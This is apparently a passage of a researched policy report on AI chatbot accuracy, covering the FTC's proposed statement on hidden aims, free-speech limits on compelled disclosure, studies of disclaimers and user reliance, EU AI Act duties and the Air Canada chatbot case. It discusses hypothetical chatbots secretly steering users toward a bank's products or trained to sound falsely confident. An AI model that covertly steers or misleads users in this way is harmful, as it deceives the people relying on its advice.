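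Competition corrects some of these problems. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cites Google, which quickly changed its chatbot in 2024 after the public criticised its ideologically charged false output. But the faults in Google's images and Grok's outbursts were obvious to everybody. If a chatbot consistently favoured one bank's pensions, its answers would look like ordinary advice, and customers would see nothing unusual to publicise.

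The case for disclosure doesn't depend on the FTC's politics. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the Washington think tank FDD, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people use them for legal, financial and medical questions. Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to January 2021, is one of the proposal's most careful critics, but he agrees with the principle. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he writes that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it objectives materially different from the ones users reasonably expect. He objects to how the FTC reasons from that principle to a promise by a whole industry.

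### Whether companies made the promise

When an implied claim isn't clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC needs evidence such as a survey. Sayyed objects that the agency instead took slogans from several companies, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket", and inferred a single promise that supposedly binds all of those companies. He considers much of this language puffery.

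ICLE takes the same view of broad slogans and adds that the companies warn users about mistakes. OpenAI says that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic tells users in its terms not to rely on answers without confirming them independently. ICLE doubts that a reasonable person would expect perfect accuracy or complete neutrality after such warnings.

The puffery argument is strong because nobody can test whether software is a thinking partner. The argument from warnings is weaker, even if users read the warnings. A customer who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes still doesn't know whether the bank has instructed it to sell her a pension. That instruction would steer every customer toward a pension, whereas mistakes should not consistently favor any one product.

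One of the FTC's own decisions makes it hard for the agency to treat silence alone as deceptive. Tech Policy Press cites *International Harvester*, a case about farm machines that could spray hot fuel. FTC staff argued that selling a product implies a basic level of safety. The Commission refused to call pure silence deceptive, because that would expand the concept of deception "virtually without limits", and found the practice unfair instead. The 2026 proposal takes no position on unfairness, so its argument depends on the implied promise.

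The evidence about users is limited too. The 90% figure comes from a *Forbes* article about Anthropic's users. Sayyed accepts that it may show reliance, but points out that it doesn't show what people think a chatbot is designed to do. Someone might accept every answer without checking it and still assume the developer designed the chatbot to be polite, cautious and law-abiding.

The FTC could settle much of this with a survey that shows people a chatbot's advertisement and asks whether they would expect paid recommendations, refusals on dangerous topics or a political slant. Most people would probably be surprised by paid recommendations but not by refusals. Their answers about political slant are harder to predict, because some people already expect it. The answers could also differ between products, since companies advertise different aims. xAI advertises a "truth-seeking" companion, while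 Anthropic has marketed Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure".

Materiality would also need evidence. Someone who uses a chatbot for her tax return may not care if it slants its answers on only a few political topics.

The FTC also has not shown that companies are secretly distorting facts. According to Sayyed, the support for the "historical injustices" example is one news story about an employee's remarks. He suggests that the FTC should hold its own policy to a standard of evidence similar to the one it sets for advertisers. He adds that it could use its power to require information from companies before it finishes the statement.

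### Which aims count as steering

The exceptions for safety are sensible, but Sayyed argues that they don't follow from the FTC's theory. A chatbot that refuses a request because of a safety rule the user never heard of steers her away from her objective, just as one with an undisclosed political aim would. He wants the FTC either to apply the principle to all hidden aims or to show that users expect some and not others. A survey might well support an exception for refusing to help with cyberattacks, since few people would expect a commercial chatbot to help with one. But the exception would then rest on what users expect, so the FTC would also have to accept what surveys found about "equity".

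The distinction Sayyed would keep between steering and hallucination is also hard to draw. A developer that keeps using a scoring method that rewards guessing has made a design choice that causes some of the model's hallucinations. The developer doesn't want false answers, so the proposal would probably excuse it. The case is less clear if the developer knows that users prefer confident answers and trains the model to sound certain so that they keep subscribing.

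"Best output" is also hard to define, because a request for advice about a marriage has no correct answer the way a question about a tax deadline does. Public Knowledge and its co-signers add that there is no neutral version of a chatbot that developers could leave unchanged. A model needs further training before it can reliably hold a conversation, and the developer's choices in that training shape every finished product.

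This is a good argument against a general standard of accuracy, but a poor one against telling customers about the pension instruction, which is a specific sentence that someone at Firm B wrote. Sayyed would limit the theory to things that can be checked, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. That limit would keep cases like the pension instruction and exclude most of the others.

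### Bias and accuracy

The FTC says a company might "suppress accuracy" in favour of "so-called 'equity'" to avoid liability under Colorado's law. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center rejects the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw its proposed policy.

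The assumption is often wrong. Suppose a lender's software correctly judges 90% of applicants from a group that makes up 80% of the total, but only 60% of the rest, because it had little data about them. Its overall accuracy is 84% (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60). If better data raises the smaller group's figure to 85%, the gap shrinks and overall accuracy rises to 89%. The FTC's own complaint against IntelliVision treated bias as a difference in error rates between groups.

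Other corrections do reduce accuracy. If two groups actually repay loans at different rates, a lender that adjusts its software to approve equal shares of both will refuse some people who would have repaid and accept some who won't. Lawmakers or a company may have good reasons to want this, but the software then predicts repayment less accurately. The FTC has described all corrections as if they were of this kind. Even when a correction does reduce accuracy, the lender buying the software often wants it to comply with discrimination law, and the correction then serves one of the lender's own aims.

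### Whether the FTC Act overrides state AI laws

Federal law can displace state law, which is called pre-emption. Congress can pre-empt state law expressly, but it didn't do so in the FTC Act. Courts can also find pre-emption where federal law takes over a whole field, where nobody could obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs what Congress intended. The FTC argues that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5.

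Few people would dispute that sentence, but the FTC names no such law. *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), which ICLE describes, involved a real impossibility. State law required makers of generic drugs to put stronger warnings on their labels, and federal law forbade them to change the labels on their own. An AI company faces no such conflict because, as Sayyed points out, it can adjust its system as a state requires and tell users it has done so, which the FTC itself accepts as a way to avoid deception. ICLE would welcome uniform federal rules on AI, but it knows of no state AI law that makes compliance with Section 5 impossible.

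The only precedent the FTC cites, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), concerned a federal law that regulated interstate gas companies in detail. Section 5, by contrast, is a general ban that has coexisted with state consumer laws for decades. Tech Policy Press notes that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called obstacle pre-emption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

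From 1 January 2027, Colorado's replacement law will cover systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Developers must provide documentation, and deployers must notify the people affected. In discrimination cases under existing law, a developer can be liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or otherwise supported. The law would be hard to challenge as requiring deception, because none of these provisions requires anyone to mislead customers and much of the law gives people more information. The same is true of the transparency duties in California's and New York's frontier AI laws.

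A policy statement would be a poor way to override state laws in any case. Public Knowledge and the other two groups point out that the Federal Communications Commission tried to enforce a 2005 policy statement on internet freedom against the cable company Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the commission's order in 2010 because such statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". The FTC can safely say that obeying a state law is no defence to deceiving people, a point Sayyed and ICLE both accept.

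### How free speech limits the FTC

The First Amendment gives advertising less protection than other speech, and gives misleading advertising none. The FTC can therefore order Workado to stop making an unsupported claim of 98% accuracy. But most chatbot answers are not advertisements, and even false statements are usually protected outside categories such as fraud and defamation. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals.

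Developers' design choices may also be protected. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws on how social media platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court explained that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be expression, and that a government may not interfere merely because it thinks the result is unbalanced. ICLE and the three digital rights groups argue that selecting training data and setting rules for a model's answers deserve the same protection. Sayyed is more cautious because *Moody* did not decide the question. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the result, asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves the decision to a language model.

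The three groups ask readers to imagine an agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a prominent notice that they put ideology ahead of accuracy. Americans would rightly object. But a newspaper that secretly sold its restaurant reviews to the restaurants would be deceiving its readers, and the First Amendment would not protect the sale. The FTC's case against the bank's pension instruction would be stronger for the same reason. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC will probably reply to the free speech objection that it only targets misleading commercial statements.

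Its choice of examples makes that reply less convincing. Nearly all the examples involve left-wing aims, and the three groups complained that the government had taken no action over Grok. Companies may also change their products without waiting for a court to rule, because an investigation is expensive. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that informal threats from officials can unconstitutionally suppress speech. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to a similar warning in February 2026, when the FTC told Apple News that its selection of stories might deceive users.

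### When the government can require a disclosure

Forcing a company to speak raises a separate problem, because the First Amendment also protects the right not to speak. The main exception comes from *Zauderer* (1985). A lawyer in Ohio had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose this. The government can require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

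*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed how narrow the exception can be. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was about the state's services and abortion was a controversial subject. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected a rule that required companies to disclose when their products had not been found free of minerals that fund war in Congo, objecting to making a company "publicly condemn itself".

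These cases allow the FTC to require a company to disclose a fact about its service, such as "The bank asked us to recommend its pension plan." The FTC probably could not make the company say "This chatbot puts ideology ahead of accuracy," because that is an accusation the company may sincerely disagree with. Sayyed thinks the FTC could avoid the constitutional problem by asking only for an accurate description of a system's aims and limits.

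A California case tests the same rule on a different disclosure. AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used for training. xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, but that preliminary ruling doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. The sources of a dataset are facts, and the three groups quote two legal scholars who think such laws are easier to defend when they require facts than when they require judgements, such as an assessment of possible bias.

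The same distinction gives a rough forecast for other compulsory disclosures in the United States:

| Required disclosure | Likely strength in court |
|---|---|
| The customer is talking to an AI | Strong, since it is a simple fact about the service |
| Sources of training data | Fairly strong, apart from the dispute over trade secrets |
| Standing instructions to the chatbot | Uncertain, because the text is a fact but may also be protected speech |
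| Scores on a test the government chooses | Weak until experts agree on what the test measures |
| The company's ideological aims | Very weak |

Standing instructions are the most useful of these for finding hidden aims, because they would include the pension instruction. The three groups think a duty to publish them might survive a free speech challenge, since the text already exists and the company wouldn't have to profess any belief. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about such instructions. But publication wouldn't reveal aims that a developer had built in through training, and a company that expected to publish its instructions might use training to replace the awkward ones.

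The groups support model cards but are wary of compulsory benchmark scores, citing reviews that found many benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to. For now, they would use test results to check claims that companies choose to make. That approach is also the closest to *Zauderer*, where the lawyer's own advertisement created the need for a warning. A state would have a good chance of defending a law that applied only to chatbot companies that advertised an accuracy figure, and required them to disclose which questions they had used.

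## What warnings achieve in law and in practice

Most chatbot companies already tell users that answers may be wrong. This disclaimer could protect the company from a charge of deception and lead people to check more answers. Courts and the FTC have decades of experience with the legal effect, but researchers have only recently begun to measure the effect on users. General warnings have done poorly in most of their experiments.

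### When a disclaimer corrects a claim

Under US law, a disclaimer can make an otherwise misleading advertisement lawful if it changes what customers understand. Sayyed criticises most of the FTC's proposal on hidden aims, but accepts its view that a disclaimer must be clear, conspicuous and in proportion to the expectation it has to remove.

In *Litton*, a company advertised that independent technicians recommended its microwave ovens, but it had surveyed only technicians at firms it had authorised. The FTC held that disclosing this in fine print did not correct the headline. In *Removatron* (1989), a case about a hair-removal machine, a federal appeals court required disclaimers to be prominent and unambiguous enough to change a claim's apparent meaning. Weaker disclaimers tend to leave customers with two contradictory messages.

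EU law reaches similar results through its ban on misleading omissions. Firm B could get its warning wrong in several ways:

| Fault | What Firm B does | Why the warning fails |
|---|---|---|
| Buried | Puts it on the ninth page of its terms | Hardly any customers see it |
| Late | Shows it after a customer has subscribed | She has already decided |
| Vague | Writes "for reference only" | She may not realise that answers can be false |
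| Wrong language | Shows it in English to Italian speakers | Some of them can't read it |
| Contradicted | Prints "98% accurate" above it in large type | She believes the number |

Italy's competition authority objected to DeepSeek's notice because it was vague and in English. Both faults are easier to fix than a contradiction between a warning and a company's other claims. A customer can read "Answers may be wrong", believe it and still expect 98 right answers in 100. To correct that impression, Firm B would have to print the 80% figure next to the 98% claim, and it would be simpler to drop the claim.

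Correct information elsewhere on a company's website may not protect the company from liability for its chatbot's answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer, even though another page of the airline's website had the right information.

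### Promises and terms of use

ICLE collected the accuracy warnings of six chatbot companies in its comments to the FTC. Here are three of them, beside phrases from the same companies' marketing:

| Company | Marketing | Warning in the terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "professional outputs that match industry standards" | Output "may not always be accurate", and users should evaluate it |
| Anthropic | "safe, accurate, and secure" | Output may contain material inaccuracies "even if they appear accurate" |
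| xAI | "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" | Users should do their own research and not rely on output as truth |

ICLE argues that warnings like these should defeat most claims that a company deceived people about accuracy. A court has to read a company's statements in context, and a specific warning should count for more than a broad slogan. In ICLE's view, a company that advertises a chatbot and clearly discloses that the chatbot makes errors has not deceived anyone, unless the company does something else wrong.

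The reply is that customers form their impression from the advertisement, often before they could have seen the terms. ICLE concedes that terms of service cannot always cure a deceptive claim, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both would probably accept that a visible warning beside the chat box is an adequate response to a complaint about "truth-seeking", and they might also accept that a clause in the terms does not cure a claim of "98% accurate".

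They would disagree more about phrases such as "match industry standards". A buyer could reasonably take this to mean she can send the work to a client without redoing it. A general warning about accuracy doesn't tell her how often that would be a mistake.

Anthropic's terms also require users to confirm answers independently, but a woman who asked a chatbot about her taxes because she couldn't afford an adviser has no easy way to do that. Google's warning is more practical in one respect, because Google names subjects, telling users not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. But if Firm B copied that clause while advertising tax help, it would be telling customers not to use the product for its only purpose. Companies may also use such terms to try to shift losses to users, which is a question of contract law.

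### What the 91% figure measures

A chatbot's errors would do little harm if users checked every answer, as they are asked to in the terms. The FTC claims that users skip this step more than 90% of the time. According to Sayyed, that claim is based on a *Forbes* article of 5 March 2026. The article's headline attributes to Anthropic the finding that 91% of users do not fact-check AI.

The headline is almost certainly based on a measurement in Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), published ten days before the article. In 8.7% of 9,830 conversations with Claude, the user visibly checked "facts and claims that matter", which leaves 91.3% with no visible check.

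But Anthropic counted conversations rather than users. It took conversations with several exchanges from one week in January 2026, and another Claude model decided whether each showed signs of checking. Someone who checks only occasionally would usually appear not to check. If every user checked in a random 8.7% of their conversations, about 84% of users would have checked at least once after 20 conversations.

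The count also misses people who checked the answer elsewhere or against what they already knew. On the other hand, Anthropic thinks its sample leans towards early adopters who are comfortable with AI, and the sample excludes very short chats. Ordinary people could therefore check more or less than 9% of answers.

In Anthropic's data, users visibly checked Claude's work in 5.5% of conversations where it produced something like a document or an app, compared with 9.2% of other conversations. Polished work may make people less suspicious, but they may also have tested it where Anthropic couldn't see, for example by running the code.

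### Experiments with general warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested ChatGPT's own warning in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other, and could then change their answer. A randomly chosen group also saw the sentence "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

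The paper's title is a little stronger than its data. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), so the warning could have cut changes of diagnosis to roughly 8% or raised them to roughly 32%, and the trial was too small to tell. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier experiments, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. Because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, the trial doesn't show whether a warning helps people catch errors.

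Bo, Wan and Anderson got a better result in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a randomised online experiment with 400 people. With an AI's help, participants either answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, or estimated quantities in pictures. On the LSAT questions, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen made people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice, without slowing them down much. Highlighting uncertain words or removing the direct answer only made people rely on the AI less and take longer. People also tended to gain more confidence when they had made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the AI.

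Blanchard and colleagues review 18 studies, including these two, and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested. In one of the studies, Spearing and colleagues taught people to be wary of AI as a source. Participants' general trust in AI fell, but specific false claims from an AI influenced them about as much as before.

Their review offers a way to understand such results. A user has to suspect that an answer is wrong, check it, find the error and then change her decision. A warning acts mainly on the first step, but most of the studies measured only the last. When a warning doesn't change people's decisions, researchers often can't tell whether people ignored it or took it seriously but couldn't find the mistake.

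Knowing about AI's weaknesses may not be enough to protect even experts. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for a randomly chosen group. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, and those with the flawed suggestions did significantly worse. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped. But if doctors were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training, a one-sentence warning below a chat box is unlikely to protect patients.

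### What models know and what users believe

A chatbot could also tell users how sure it is of each answer. This would help only if the model's confidence tracked its accuracy and users understood the message. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied both conditions in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. The 301 participants, all in the United States, each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

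The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People reading the models' normal explanations scored 59% to 60%, while the models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%. The models therefore contained useful information about their likely errors that did not reach users. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers.

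People responded to words such as "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording always matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the existing ratings where the two agreed. In that subset, people estimated more accurately whether the chatbot was right, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across the experiments, participants followed the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right on 39% of the same questions. They could sense that an answer was doubtful but had no better one. A taxpayer who can phone an adviser may be able to get a better answer, so the same warning could help her more.

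Links to sources address this problem because they make checking easier. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues reported a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with an AI's help. The features of the answers had different effects:

| Feature of the answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
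|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Links to sources | Rose, but less | Fell |

People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation visibly contradicted itself. An explanation alone may make an answer seem complete without making it easier to check.

Giving users more detail about an AI's uncertainty can make them rely on it more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking the uncertainty of individual words led people to agree with the AI more often. People who saw a different format, which showed uncertainty about relations within the answer, clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches. They seem to have used the AI's uncertainty ratings in place of their own checks. That could save time if the ratings are good, but it doesn't protect users when a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

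### The vanishing medical disclaimer

Some chatbots have largely stopped warning users that they are not doctors. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted answers stating that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. The average share fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

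The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but 0.3% of those on medication safety. For image questions, the study reports that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% figure doesn't match the study's own results for each 2025 model, whose simple average is about 10%, mostly because Google's Gemini still gave many disclaimers. The researchers used the models through developer interfaces, so they would have missed any permanent notice on a chatbot's own website.

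They did not count advice to see a doctor, which is an important omission. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in July 2025 on 227 real patients' questions. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised consulting a professional, and urgent cases got stronger advice. Statements like "I'm not a doctor" had become rare, but advice to see a doctor is probably more useful to a worried patient because it tells her what to do.

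Results also vary with the task and the definition of a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in answers about mammograms from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found them in 82.8% of newer models' text answers about low back pain, but in 28% of their answers to questions with images.

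The reason some disclaimers disappeared is uncertain. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who suggests that companies may be trying to win trust as they compete for users. Developers may also have felt less need for disclaimers as their models improved. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the models that read images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers.

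The loss of disclaimers may matter less than it seems, because they are a poor guide to which answers are dangerous. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* compared the two models' answers on ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no relation to the share that could have harmed the patient.

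### General and specific warnings

A general warning tells people that any answer may be wrong. A specific one names tasks at which the system often fails, such as tax questions about foreign income. Blanchard and colleagues consider specific warnings more promising, mainly because a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong found that, in three fields, describing where an AI tended to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately. The evidence is still thin, and none of the reviewed studies compared risky and safe subjects in the same experiment, so it isn't known whether people become more careful merely because a question is medical.

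A hypothetical example shows why a specific warning could do more. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong, with 40 of those errors among 200 answers about self-employment. Suppose also that users check 9% of all the answers at random and catch every error in the answers they check. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because people often check an answer and miss the mistake.

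| Situation | Answers checked | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90 | About 45 |
| A general warning doubles checking | 180 | About 41 |
| A specific warning makes users check half the answers about self-employment, and no others | 100 | 30 |
| No warning, but the company halves the errors | 90 | About 23 |

A one-line notice that doubled the amount of checking would be remarkably successful, but more than four-fifths of the errors would remain. The specific warning removes many more errors with far fewer checks, because one in five answers about self-employment is wrong, compared with about one in 80 of the rest. Firm B could write such a warning only if it had tested its chatbot on different kinds of question. As the last row illustrates, the company can usually do more about errors than its customers can.

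Too many warnings can also do harm. The same warning on every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to check, and they may stop noticing it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises this possibility and an opposite one, that people take the warning as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. Both are plausible, but field studies are rare, so nobody knows how people react after months of daily use.

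Some users may instead become too distrustful. If a warning made people in the invented example ignore 100 answers at random, they would avoid about five errors but lose 95 correct answers. A similar problem arises in medicine. A third of the questions in the study by Reis and colleagues concerned symptoms that people could treat at home or have examined later, yet GPT-4o, Claude and Grok still recommended seeing a professional in most of those cases. Patients who follow that advice may pay for unnecessary appointments, and if they learn to ignore it, they may not seek care when they urgently need it.

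### The case against mandated disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make a general argument that mandatory disclosure rarely works and that lawmakers should rely on it much less. For a disclosure to help, lawmakers have to choose the right facts, companies have to present them well, and people have to notice, read, understand and use them. Many people drop out at each of the last four steps. If 60% of customers got through each one, only about 13% would benefit.

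They also argue that disclosures compete for people's attention. Each notice may seem reasonable on its own, but nobody has time to read all the notices that companies must provide. Lawmakers like disclosure because it costs the government little and provokes less opposition than other rules. They can therefore end up requiring it instead of something more effective, such as a minimum standard of accuracy.

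The experiments with general warnings mostly support Ben-Shahar and Schneider. But disclosure can help customers who never read it. If Firm B had to publish that its chatbot was right only 35% of the time for self-employed people, a journalist could compare it with a rival, and the bank could refuse to renew its contract. Firm B might improve the chatbot to avoid publishing such a low number. Regulators and courts can use published test results too. The FTC's case against Workado drew on results that the Norwegian students had published, which few of Workado's customers had probably seen.

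This reply works only for disclosures that can be checked. "AI can make mistakes" contains nothing that a reviewer could compare or a regulator could test. The reply therefore supports publishing error rates by type of question much better than it supports requiring another line of small print.

Authorities could also use experiments to find out whether a notice works. Firm B could show its warning to a random half of its customers, ask both halves how many of the chatbot's answers they expect to be right, and count how many in each half open a link to the official tax guidance. The results would matter in law too, because a disclaimer has to change what people understand. If a significant minority of customers who had seen the warning still expected 98 right answers in 100, the advertisement would remain deceptive.

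## Which company is responsible

A customer who missed a warning, or read it and couldn't use it, may suffer a loss that several companies helped to cause. The AI Act, consumer law and the rules on compensation use different criteria to assign responsibility, so an authority may act against one company while the customer has to sue another.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The AI Act places most duties on the provider. Article 16 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make sure the system meets the Act's requirements and to put its name on the system, packaging or documents (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*). An employer or an authority then knows whom to contact when something goes wrong.

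A deployer mainly has to use the system properly. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to:

- follow the instructions for use
- have competent staff oversee the system, with the authority to do so
- check that any data they feed into it suits its purpose
- monitor it, and if following the instructions may create a risk, stop using it and tell the provider and the authority
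- keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- inform the workers and other people it affects

The list doesn't include testing whether the provider's accuracy figures are true. An employer that followed the instructions for a hiring tool could rely on a false figure in them without breaching this article.

A deployer, a reseller or any other company can also take over the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* describes three ways this can happen:

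| What the company does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market | A recruitment agency sells another firm's CV-ranking software as its own |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system | An employer retrains the software on its own past hires |
| Changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk | The bank uses the tax chatbot to judge who is creditworthy |

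In the last example, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system in place of Firm B, but Firm B still has to help. Since the July 2026 amendment, the first provider's duties expressly include telling the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes". If Firm B knew that its chatbot was 35% accurate for self-employed people, the bank could insist on being told.

Firm B can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. That is fair to Firm B, which never agreed to support credit scoring. But a bank that ignored the restriction would have no right to know the faults of the chatbot it was using to judge borrowers. Firm B has a second reason to include the restriction, because draft guidelines that Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises treat a provider as having intended high-risk uses if it presents its system as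 broadly applicable without excluding them.

Firm A's position is less likely to change. If Firm B built a high-risk system on Firm A's model, the two would need a written agreement on the information and technical access Firm B needs. Firm B would not normally become the provider of the model itself. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that this happens only with certain modifications, and the Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few chatbot companies use close to that much.

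Answering tax questions isn't a high-risk use, so none of the three situations in Article 25 covers the bank's ordinary use of the chatbot. The Act's general definition of a provider could still cover the bank. If the bank had paid Firm B to develop a chatbot and offered it as "BankTax", the bank would be the provider and would have to tell customers that they are talking to an AI. If it only put its logo on Firm B's finished product, it is less clear whether the bank would be the provider, because Article 25's rule about names covers only high-risk systems.

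### The company that deals with the consumer

Responsibility under consumer law depends less on who built a product than on who misled the buyer. That is usually the company whose name the buyer sees, since it chose what to tell her. Italy's competition authority investigated ScaleUp, which sold access to other companies' models, but not the developers of those models. The FTC pursued Workado rather than the students who had trained its model. Aesthetify pointed out in court that an outside firm had trained its chatbot, but this did not help its case.

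Believing its supplier does not help a company much either. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised certain hotels as exclusive to its customers on particular dates. The hotels had promised this in their contracts, then broke the promise. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the advertisement could be an unfair practice even if the agency had taken all reasonable care. A bank that repeats Firm B's "98% accurate" claim on its website is in a similar position.

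A supplier is also liable if it takes part in misleading consumers. The *Trento Sviluppo* case began when a shop in Italy ran out of a laptop that a leaflet had advertised at a low price. The Italian authority fined both the shop and the company that had organised the promotion. Firm B would be in that company's position if it wrote the text for the bank's tax page. If Firm B only mentioned the figure to the bank's managers and they decided on their own to publish it, the case against Firm B under this directive would be weaker.

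### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the date the airline issued the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline said it would not consider requests made after the trip. Moffatt booked flights there and back at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November.

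Air Canada refused. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and promised to have it updated, but pointed to the link. The airline later argued before the tribunal that:

- it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot
- Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website
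- the terms of its tariff excluded the claim

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was wrong, that the airline was careless in making it, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. A seller owes its customers such a duty, and the other points were fairly easy to prove.

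Air Canada gave no reason for its first defence. Rivers wrote that it amounted to claiming the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a claim press reports often attribute to the airline itself. He called the defence "a remarkable submission" and held that a chatbot is "still just a part of Air Canada's website", so the airline was as responsible for the chatbot's words as for those on a fixed page. On the second defence, he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The third failed because Air Canada never produced the relevant part of the tariff.

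Moffatt won C$650.88, the difference between the fares paid and the bereavement fares, both including taxes and charges. Interest of $36.14 and fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02. The tribunal seems to have added up the cost of the two tickets incorrectly, using a total that was $10 too low.

The case is famous partly because the defence was so easy to mock, but it has limited legal force. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision, and it doesn't bind courts in Canada or anywhere else. Hedley's message to fellow lawyers five days after the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, was more impressed, but considered it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

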